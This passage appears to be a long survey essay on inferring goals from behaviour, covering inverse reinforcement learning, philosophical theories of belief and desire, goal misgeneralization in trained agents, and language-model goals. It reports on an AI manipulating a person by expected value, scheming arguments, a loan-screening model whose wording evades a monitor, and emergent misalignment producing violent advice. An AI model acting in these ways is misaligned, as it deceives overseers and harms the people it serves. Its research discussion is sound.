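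How much a person wants to avoid further thinking is another unknown. Suppose another hour of research would raise a person's chance of choosing the better of two apartments by 10 percentage points, and the person decides not to do it. The better apartment may be worth an extra $500 to them, which makes the research worth $50 on average, and they would pay $60 to avoid it. Or the better apartment may be worth an extra $5,000, which makes the research worth $500, and they would pay $600 to avoid it. They would stop in both cases, so the decision does not show whether they care little about the apartment or find research very unpleasant.

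Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model of limited planning to real people: 52 who crossed a road on foot in one game and 47 who overtook cars on a highway in another. The method infers a single reward and how many steps ahead the player looks in each situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first game and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

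Inferred planning depth also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were. This is independent evidence that the method measures something real about how people plan, but it does not show that the inferred reward is right, because Kim and colleagues had no true reward to compare it with. They found that the inferred reward was consistent with the reward from the standard method, so the better predictions seem to come mainly from a better planner.

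Limited planning can make a person's goals easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed only in how much speed mattered, and the observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver was planning. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four reward functions led to much the same maneuver, and the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led it to overtake by leaving the road, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

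### Human judgments of what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann's own suggestion starts from the fact that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. The impossibility theorem applies to people too, so to do so they must already share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of these, with enough data, would let the rest be inferred.

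One candidate comes from the paper's poker example, in which the steps behind Alice's decision to call Bob's bet show whether she is trying to win. Applying this to a real person would require finding the brain process that estimates the chance of winning and confirming that it does so. The example is a thought experiment that the paper does not test.

A simpler way to find out what Alice wants would be to watch her play after she has seen Bob's cards. If she folds a hand that she knows would win, most people would conclude that she wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret each other. For example, they rule out the possibility that Alice wants to win but systematically does the opposite of what she should.

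Another appendix applies the idea to manipulation. Suppose an AI can change a person, by propaganda or even brain surgery, so that they start pursuing something new. Their later behavior could mean either that they now rationally pursue a new goal or that they still have their old goal but can no longer act on it. Most people would choose the second explanation, and an AI could adopt that judgment as a normative assumption.

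But making the first explanation unlikely may not be enough to protect the person. An AI might give that explanation a probability of 1%, for example. If it leaves the person alone, they achieve 10 units of their original goal. If it manipulates them, they achieve 30 units of a new goal that is very easy to satisfy, and still 9.9 units of the old one. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.1, so the AI chooses it.

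Relying on human judgment also requires choosing whose judgment to use. Participants in Evans and colleagues' study split 54 to 46 over whether someone preferred a cafe to a donut store. They would probably agree more about obvious blunders and less about the most important choices in people's lives.

### When the assumed bias is slightly wrong

None of these assumptions will be exactly true of a person, so we need to know how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as an assumption becomes less accurate. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with eight kinds of deviation from perfect planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The observer had to identify the true reward from 64 possibilities.

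An observer who treated a biased agent as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored its behavior and kept the initial probabilities. In one example, an agent that sees only four steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward because it hasn't noticed a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes the agent knows about both concludes that the larger reward can't be much better.

The observer could often avoid this by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. An observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steeply discounting the future and ignoring everything after a certain number of steps, also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

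Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a more accurate model of a person need not lead to a more accurate estimate of the person's reward. Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any assumed model and any record of behavior, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible squared error.

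In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behavior barely differs from the model. But an observer who sees the person choose 1 will infer a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person has to deviate from the model on exactly the actions that were recorded.

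Their second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that behavior responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/*c*) × (average divergence between the model and the person),

where *c* is a positive number that depends on how strongly behavior responds to the reward. Halving the divergence halves this limit. The condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

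Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the play of ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-perfect play toward how these people really played, the error in the inferred position shrank. They found no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

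Skalse and Abate's theorems, in which a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, seem to conflict with this result because their observer knows less about the goal. Hong and colleagues' observer had to find a single number, such as the position of the pad, and they assumed that a correct model of the person would determine it. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones in which large shaping rewards cancel out. A slightly wrong planner therefore does much less damage if the observer has already ruled out most goals, but ruling them out requires another assumption about what the agent wants.

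### Agents with a known goal

If a method cannot recover the reward that researchers wrote into a simulated agent, even though the agent fits all of the method's assumptions, there is little reason to trust it with people. Success is less informative, because it shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

If Shah and colleagues' experiment included the perfect planner's sign-flipped twin as a thirteenth agent, the twin and the planner would give identical demonstrations, so the method that starts near optimal would infer the same reward for both. The researchers would count this as a success for the planner and a disastrous failure for the twin, but they could tell the two apart only because they had programmed them.

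Real people have no program to check. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is good at predicting what researchers can observe, but less useful for determining whether a model has found the right values for what they can't observe. Chan and colleagues considered asking people to report their reward functions along with their behavior, but decided against it because the reports could be biased too, and researchers who misunderstood those biases would never discover their mistake.

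This difficulty didn't arise in the landing game because Hong and colleagues assumed that the players were trying to reach the pad. That is reasonable for people playing a simple game for a researcher, but it means they would have mistaken a player who wanted to crash for a bad pilot.

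## Whether there is a fact about what a system wants

When two accounts of what a person or a trained network wants fit the behavior equally well, one may be right even though nobody can tell which. Alternatively, there may be no fact about what the person or network wants.

Philosophers have long argued about this question as it applies to people. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a particular virus. On the second, called interpretationism, it is more like whether they have style or talent.

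### Patterns that are really there

Dennett's position lies between these views and starts from prediction. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, or by assuming that it works as its designers intended. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will pick a move that helps it do so. Dennett calls this the **intentional stance**, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He estimates that in chess this usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves.

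*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains when such attributions are true using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture is generated by a simple rule, such as ten black dots followed by ten white dots and so on, and random errors then change some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, identifying each one takes about 10 bits, so sending the rule and its exceptions takes little more than 90 bits. If there are too many errors, using the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

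Beliefs and desires are real in the same way. If someone throws a brick at a man, we expect him to duck because he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. To predict this from physics, we would have to trace the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves. The everyday explanation sometimes fails, but we can treat its failures as noise, like the stray dots.

The degenerate explanations of the student's day do badly by this standard. To write down the reward for "whatever the student does", an observer must either list what the student does, which predicts nothing new, or rely on a more useful explanation to generate the list. The sign-flipped twin is harder to dismiss, but an observer who takes the intentional stance rules it out by assuming from the start that agents mostly do what serves their goals.

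Dennett accepts that this can leave two accounts tied. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a compact account of what a third person, Ella, believes and wants, and both accounts predict her well over the years. The two usually agree. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither man can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his account, so each treats them as noise. They might disagree about something as trivial as whether Ella will order steak or lobster, or as grave as whether she will take her own life. Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of these accounts the true description of Ella's mind. An account can still be plainly wrong, which becomes clear when its defender needs increasingly strange excuses to save it.

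A footnote in *Real Patterns* describes a case even closer to the chess program that loses its queen. Two people agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they think it is carrying out different computations. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Other philosophers hoped that the right constraints would leave fewer equally good interpretations. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. If a stranger says the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, for example, we can translate it as "it is raining" only by assuming that the stranger has noticed the rain. The interpreter can work out both by following Davidson's **principle of charity**,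 which is to look for a reading on which the speaker is consistent, mostly right about the world, and in favor of good things, all by the interpreter's own standards.

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) posed a more general problem. Given every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how each particle in him moves and would move in other circumstances, we have to derive his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how far the physical facts determine these things, not how anyone could find them out.

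Two of Lewis's six principles provide most of the constraints on goals. The **rationalization principle** requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that his action is the best option in light of them, or tied for best. Lewis's version of charity requires Karl to have roughly the basic values that we have, or would have had in his place. The table applies both principles to the five explanations of the student who studies in the morning and plays in the evening.

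| Explanation | Rational choices, out of two | How charity judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 2, since all options tie | implausible, because people want things |
| Wants exactly what they do | 2 | plausible for one day, absurd for a whole life |
| Wants the opposite of what they do | 0 | implausible |
| Wants to study, but is weak-willed in the evening | 1 | plausible |
| Dislikes studying, but plans perversely | 1 | a plausible dislike, but a strange way to act on it |

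Rationalization alone favors the two degenerate explanations at the top, since a student who wants nothing can never choose badly. It also doesn't separate the weak-willed student from the sign-flipped twin, because each acts irrationally once. But if a longer record shows that the student also studies at three other times of day, the weak-willed explanation makes four of the five choices rational and the sign-flipped explanation makes only one rational, which breaks the tie.

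Charity then rules out the interpretation that the student wants nothing. It also counts against the interpretation that the student wants everything they do, once the record is long enough to include spelling mistakes and missed buses. But over a single day, wanting to study in the morning and play games in the evening is an ordinary preference, and it is hard to distinguish from weakness of will, even in real life.

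Another of Lewis's principles, that people's statements normally express their beliefs, might help here. When the student sighs about having to study, we want to treat the sigh as evidence of a desire. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it.

### Lewis's later constraints

Lewis revised the theory over the next two decades. Edward Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs the later version from Lewis's papers and letters. The main part of that version is a set of principles of fit, which concern both what a person actually does and what they would do after receiving any possible evidence. For example, Karl can be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run away if he did.

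Lewis recognized that many combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior. In the umbrella example, for instance, the pessimist's attitudes and the dandy's fit equally well. Lewis therefore added principles of humanity, which favor the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life. If the pessimist and the dandy have both lived in a town where it rains every second day, these principles favor the belief that the probability of rain is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

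The principles of humanity also limit what people can want for its own sake. Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Desires should also have reasonably natural contents, meaning they shouldn't divide the world in contrived ways. One of Lewis's examples of a contrived desire is to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks. This constraint would exclude many of the strange rewards that the worst-case theorems about inverse reinforcement learning rely on.

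One objection is that all these standards belong to the interpreter. Karl's brain, for example, contains no rule against craving mud. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on our opinion of what is worth wanting, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The more serious answer is that the principles define the words "belief" and "desire". If a state has nothing like the role that common sense gives to desires, it isn't a desire, just as an animal without feathers isn't a bird. Elliott stresses that Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behavior. The theory describes a role, and the desire is whatever physical state fills it.

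This answer works better for people than for unfamiliar systems. If we interpret an AI charitably, by attributing values close to our own, we may take one with alien goals for a well-meaning one that makes many mistakes, which is the error alignment researchers want to avoid. Lewis allowed for differences in evidence and upbringing, so an interpreter could take a model's training into account. But he also admitted that common sense does not specify how training changes even a person's basic values, and it is even less helpful for neural networks.

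What a system wants may also depend on which other systems it is compared with. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a certain number. In one defective unit, that state has unusual effects. We would still say that the unit has stored the number, because that is what the state does in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, a person might want to be famous because he is in the state that makes most people seek fame, even if it has no such effect on him. For a language model, the comparison group is unclear. It might be other copies of the same network, earlier versions of it, or all models with the same architecture, and these could give different answers. Lewis acknowledged that a person's attitudes are indeterminate when the choice of group is unclear.

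### What to make of the remaining ties

Some differences between interpretations that fit the behavior equally well don't matter. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Doubling every reward is a change of this sort. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also preserves the behavior, but it matters because it changes what an assistant should do. Philosophers disagree about what could determine the right interpretation in such cases.

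Dennett answers that no fact settles which account is correct, and that observers may choose whichever suits their purposes. The best reply is that if extra computing time makes the losing chess program win, something in the program must already have made that true, even when both explanations fitted its games. Dennett similarly concedes that a close enough look at Ella's brain might reveal what she is about to do, though an observer who looks that closely has given up the intentional stance. That is a fair defense of everyday psychology, which has to work without brain scans, but it is much less help to engineers, who can inspect a system and need to know what will happen when they upgrade it.

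The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have looked inside a system to find out what it wants. On his view, beliefs and desires are real only if they match structures in the brain, which he took to be sentences in a "language of thought". Everyday psychology gives only a rough picture of these structures, so two interpretations may seem equally good until someone finds the structures themselves. For a traditional chess engine, examining the internal structures can clearly settle which interpretation is correct.

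Dennett replied with another set of pictures. The process that makes them scatters dots around five centers, then repeatedly picks a small window at random and gives every dot in it the majority color. This produces five sharp-edged bars, much like those in the earlier pictures, without any rule for drawing bars. Evolution and learning could similarly produce orderly behavior without any internal representation of that order. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics even though no bird contains a statement of those principles.

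Fodor's view also faces a difficulty when there is an inner structure to find. Suppose an engineer discovers that a chess program attaches a number to every position. The number is a score if the program picks moves that raise it and a penalty if the program picks moves that lower it, but the engineer can't tell which from the number alone. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* applies a similar standard to beliefs, counting an internal representation as a belief only if it is generally true, fits with the system's other representations, appears across different subjects, and helps produce the system's output. Looking inside can therefore rule out many explanations, but observers still have to interpret what they find by what it does.

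Lewis held that the best overall theory of Karl and others like him is automatically the correct one. If several theories tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those theories conflict. Lewis expected some indeterminacy. For example, a compulsive thief's desires may be so confused that no interpretation satisfies every principle, and different compromises may be equally good. But Lewis refused to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints."

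This position is weak because no example could refute it. The pessimist and the dandy both satisfy the rationalization principle perfectly, and Lewis can respond by adding principles of humanity. If someone finds a tie under those principles, a defender can reply that another one is missing. The search for further principles could still be worthwhile, and with people it has often led to successful interpretations. But we can only hope that it will end with a single answer, and that hope gives little guidance about a system that the concept of desire did not evolve to describe.

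### Applying this to language models

Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for a language model to have beliefs and desires, since attributing them only has to explain its behavior well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) counts an explanation as good if it makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances, and is easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but covers hardly any circumstances, because we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. "She wants coffee" covers more, since it predicts that a woman will go to the café, stop after a few cups, and perhaps come back tomorrow.

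Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the model's training and internal weights explain these answers, but nobody can use them to predict the answers by hand. It is much easier to predict the answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Even an invented answer can fit this explanation. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model contradicted itself about everything, the explanation would fail, and interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

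Lederman and Mahowald also argue that models can introduce new names, for example by calling Robespierre "Marion Starlight" in a story. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to, so they take this as some evidence that models have intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) instead start from the claim that models can't plausibly have the right intentions, and conclude that what models write has no literal meaning.

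Examples like Lu support attributing beliefs more than attributing goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that interpretationists can't attribute one without the other. On their account, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. They think the instability of models may be the most serious obstacle, because a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behavior. It is hard to see such a system as pursuing one goal by various means.

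They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to write a good poem and another wants to win at chess. They also suggest that the model might instead have a single stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe in order to achieve it. The same transcripts could fit either many sincere agents or a single insincere one, so choosing between them is another case of the original problem.

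AI agents that write and test software over many steps give interpretationists better evidence, since they make plans and revise them when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents get their objectives from the user, often start each session without memory, and respond to a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have goals, but they expect the question to become easier for those who, like Fodor, look for internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

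*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two often lets an observer infer the third. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner about needing to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner can be fairly sure what the dog wants, and so can test what it believes, for instance by acting skeptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so the observer has only the actions to infer them from. The beliefs also shift with the prompt, and a prompt meant to change what a model believes may instead lead it to play a role.

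The paper compares the claim that a model wants whatever its training rewarded to the claim that every animal wants to spread its genes. The claim about animals is true at some level of abstraction, but spreading genes isn't a motive that explains what an animal does from moment to moment.

In the paper's example, training rewarded a loan-screening model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or acquired a reflex that links certain nationalities to harsher words. The researchers guess that it is a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could tell.

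### Whether goals are parts of a system

Some forecasts about AI depend on what kind of thing a goal is. One argument is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing something else. A schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, while an AI that isn't scheming must have benign motives, so there seem to be more possible schemers. Training therefore seems more likely to produce one.

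Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument. Their main objection is that a larger number of possibilities does not make an outcome more likely. They also reject the idea that an AI's behavior flows from a distinct goal inside it, which they call goal realism. They think of goals as descriptions of behavior. If there is no distinct inner goal, it makes no sense to count the candidates for it, and researchers should ask directly how a system will behave in various situations.

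Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an argument of Fodor's about frogs. As long as all the small black dots near a frog are flies, natural selection cannot favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope instead question the assumption that the frog must have exactly one of these goals.

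Belrose later explained that the argument against goal realism was a fallback. Anyone who agrees that we can't infer how probable possibilities are by counting them can ignore it. It was meant for readers who think such counting is legitimate when the possibilities are basic enough, as inner goals would be if they existed.

One reply is that training may well create something like a slot for a goal. A single search procedure that can work toward many goals may be more compact than a separate routine for each, and training may favor compact solutions for the same reason that large networks generalize to new data at all. Traditional chess engines certainly have such a slot, so inner goals are possible, and the dispute is about whether training produces them.

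A more important reply is that a system can have a goal without having a slot for it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of surprise attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, even if nothing in the program represents them and each one arises separately from its search. Scheming could be a pattern like this. If Belrose and Pope are right about slots, there may be no separate goal for researchers to find inside a scheming system, but its behavior would be just as dangerous.

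Those who think a goal is an inner representation need to say what makes a representation a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that a goal controls behavior rationally and combines with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon will train for it. If they also want to avoid injury, they will increase the distance gradually, and if they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch.

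Combining goals is different from combining behaviors. Suppose a rat has learned two routes to a large piece of yellow cheese, one passing a piece of blue cheese and the other a piece of pink cheese. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the yellow cheese and miss the other two pieces. A rat that can combine the goals will plan a new route that collects all three.

Psychologists use an experiment on animals that can distinguish a goal from a habit when both explain the animal's earlier behavior equally well. After a rat has learned where to find water in a maze, they move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they count this as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit. The test assumes that the rat notices the change and still wants water.

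Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences, which have both a form and a meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing, just as two different sentences can. Some preferences, however, can't be expressed by any reward function.

The student's day shows this. Suppose the student is happy to study both morning and evening, or to play both morning and evening, but dislikes mixing the two. A reward function that depends only on the time of day and the current action assigns four numbers, one for each action at each time. The two acceptable days together use each number once, and so do the two mixed days. Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the acceptable days can't both score higher than the mixed ones.

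Suppose an observer considers only such reward functions and sees this student study all day on Monday and play all day on Tuesday. The observer would conclude that the student doesn't care whether they study or play, and would expect about half of all days to mix the two, when in fact none would. Letting the evening state record what the student did in the morning would solve the problem, but the observer would first have to suspect that someone could want to spend the whole day on one activity.

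## Trained agents that keep their skills and seem to pursue a different goal

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding it for good results. They write the reward function, so they know exactly what the training rewarded, but they still have to find out whether the trained agent pursues it. In several well-known experiments, agents seem to keep their skills when their surroundings change but use them to pursue a different goal from the one that was rewarded.

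### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

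During training, getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so the data favored neither. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, new agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, observing an agent in varied environments helps to identify its reward.

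How often an agent gets the coin is weak evidence of its goal, because the route to the end of the level often passes through the coin. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the impossibility theorem about planners and rewards, later repeated the experiment with other researchers. In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that cycled randomly through three rightward moves.

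### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this failure **goal misgeneralization**. An agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimizing a different reward function. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any trained model with two definitions:

- A model is **capable** of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch.
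- Its behavior is **consistent with a goal** in that setting if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one.

In one example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the new bot and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary failure of ability.

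These definitions do not require the goal to be unique or to be represented inside the model. Shah and colleagues also gave a language model ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" This is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, but few people would say that the model wanted to ask.

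Armstrong and colleagues adapted a CoinRun agent to displaced coins with only 100,000 further training steps, and its success rate rose to 71.7%. This suggests that the original agent was capable of collecting coins in the sense defined above. But the tuning could have redirected a skill the agent already had, or it could have taught the agent to recognize coins in new places. Either way, the agent counts as capable under that definition, but explaining why it originally missed the coin requires knowing which of the two happened.

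### Rival explanations of the same run

Langosco and colleagues mention in their introduction that an agent might not recognize a coin that has moved. So the CoinRun agent might want to reach the end, or it might want the coin but recognize it only in its usual place. It might also want nothing and have learned only reflexes, such as jumping at gaps. The table lists observations that could help decide between each pair of explanations.

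| Explanations | Would separate them | Would not separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the end, or wants the coin but cannot recognize it elsewhere | A level that forks into two identical endings, with a coin in its usual place in only one | Moving the coin anywhere else, since either agent would run past it |
| Wants the end, or has only reflexes | A level where the agent can reach the end only by an unfamiliar detour to the left | More levels like those in training, since good enough reflexes would handle them too |
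| Wants the coin but cannot recognize it elsewhere, or has only reflexes | Teaching the network to recognize coins anywhere, without rewarding it for taking them, and seeing whether it starts to collect them | Another run to the end of a level, since either agent would make it |

An agent that passed the detour test would probably be trying to reach the end, but one that failed might have the same goal and be bad at detours.

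*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing an agent's intention by checking whether it would still behave the same way if it already had what it supposedly wants. When the coin is directly in front of the standard CoinRun agent, the agent still travels to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Agents trained with coins in many places stop traveling to the end when the coin is in front of them, which suggests they intended to get it. However, the test assumes that the agent knows the coin is there. An agent that wanted the coin but couldn't recognize it in an unusual place would also run past it.

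The closest thing to the fork test is a measurement by Langosco and colleagues. Their training method produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The coin was in its usual place at the end, so a failure to recognize it elsewhere can't explain why it made no difference there.

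But the critic does not choose the moves, and its estimates turned out not to match the actor's behavior. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. "Wants to move right" therefore describes the agent better than "wants to reach the wall". An engineer who looked inside the network for an evaluation function, as one might in a chess engine, would have found the critic and inferred the wrong goal.

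In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a CoinRun agent had no concept of the coin. They trained two systems to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. The first received the game screen and asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the agent's internal summary of the screen. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the summary contained no usable information about the coin.

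This seems to support the idea that the agent couldn't recognize the coin, but it also makes it harder to say that the agent wanted it. If nothing in the network ever represented the coin, even during training, it is unclear what would make the agent's goal the coin rather than the place where the coin used to be. The evidence is indirect, though. A system for which ledges were useful may have had little need to detect coins. Also, in Langosco and colleagues' agents, the critic's estimate occasionally responded to the part of the image that showed the coin.

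### Reflexes and goals

Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it. This looks like a reflex. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and saw only the current image, so they could only react to what was on the screen and could not have known that they had been jumping for some time. The reflex explanation therefore correctly describes how such an agent works, but describing it as having a goal is still useful if the goal summarizes its reactions well enough to predict new ones.

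Langosco and colleagues tried to make this comparison precise. Their method calculates how probable a path is if an agent seeking some goal produced it, and how probable it is if a fixed table of reactions did. On a small grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the tables it considered could react only to the kind of square directly ahead. A table that also used the agent's position could have produced the path to the old location. They did not apply the method to CoinRun, and note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

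Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score per agent, much like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back. If an agent's choices were unrelated reflexes, its choices between some pairs would not help predict its choices between the others.

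The agents' choices were therefore orderly in situations that training had never covered. This is evidence against the agents having many unrelated reflexes, but a single reflex to approach some shapes more strongly than others would produce the same order. The choices also depended on each agent's training history. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after training switched to a second goal without those features, and reversing the order of the two goals could change their final preferences, so the last reward an agent was trained on is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

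### A preference for yellow

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to pursue color more than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) investigated this preference by training more than 1,000 agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found that the original game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent that ignored the line therefore often couldn't have seen it. They fixed this in a simpler maze, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

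They explain this by how computers store color. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and chance differences between training runs determine which it uses. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, and a green line looks the same to it as a yellow one. The agents' choices between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. A few agents' behavior didn't fit any simple explanation.

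We could say that an agent of this kind wants green things, or that it wants the line and has poor color vision. Both descriptions predict the same choices, and nothing about its training supports one over the other. So even the division between what the agent prefers and what it can perceive depends on the observer.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a similar-looking effect in language models. They took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. They called this **emergent misalignment**. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the requests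 presented the insecure code as educational. The second control suggests that the model learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as from the code itself.

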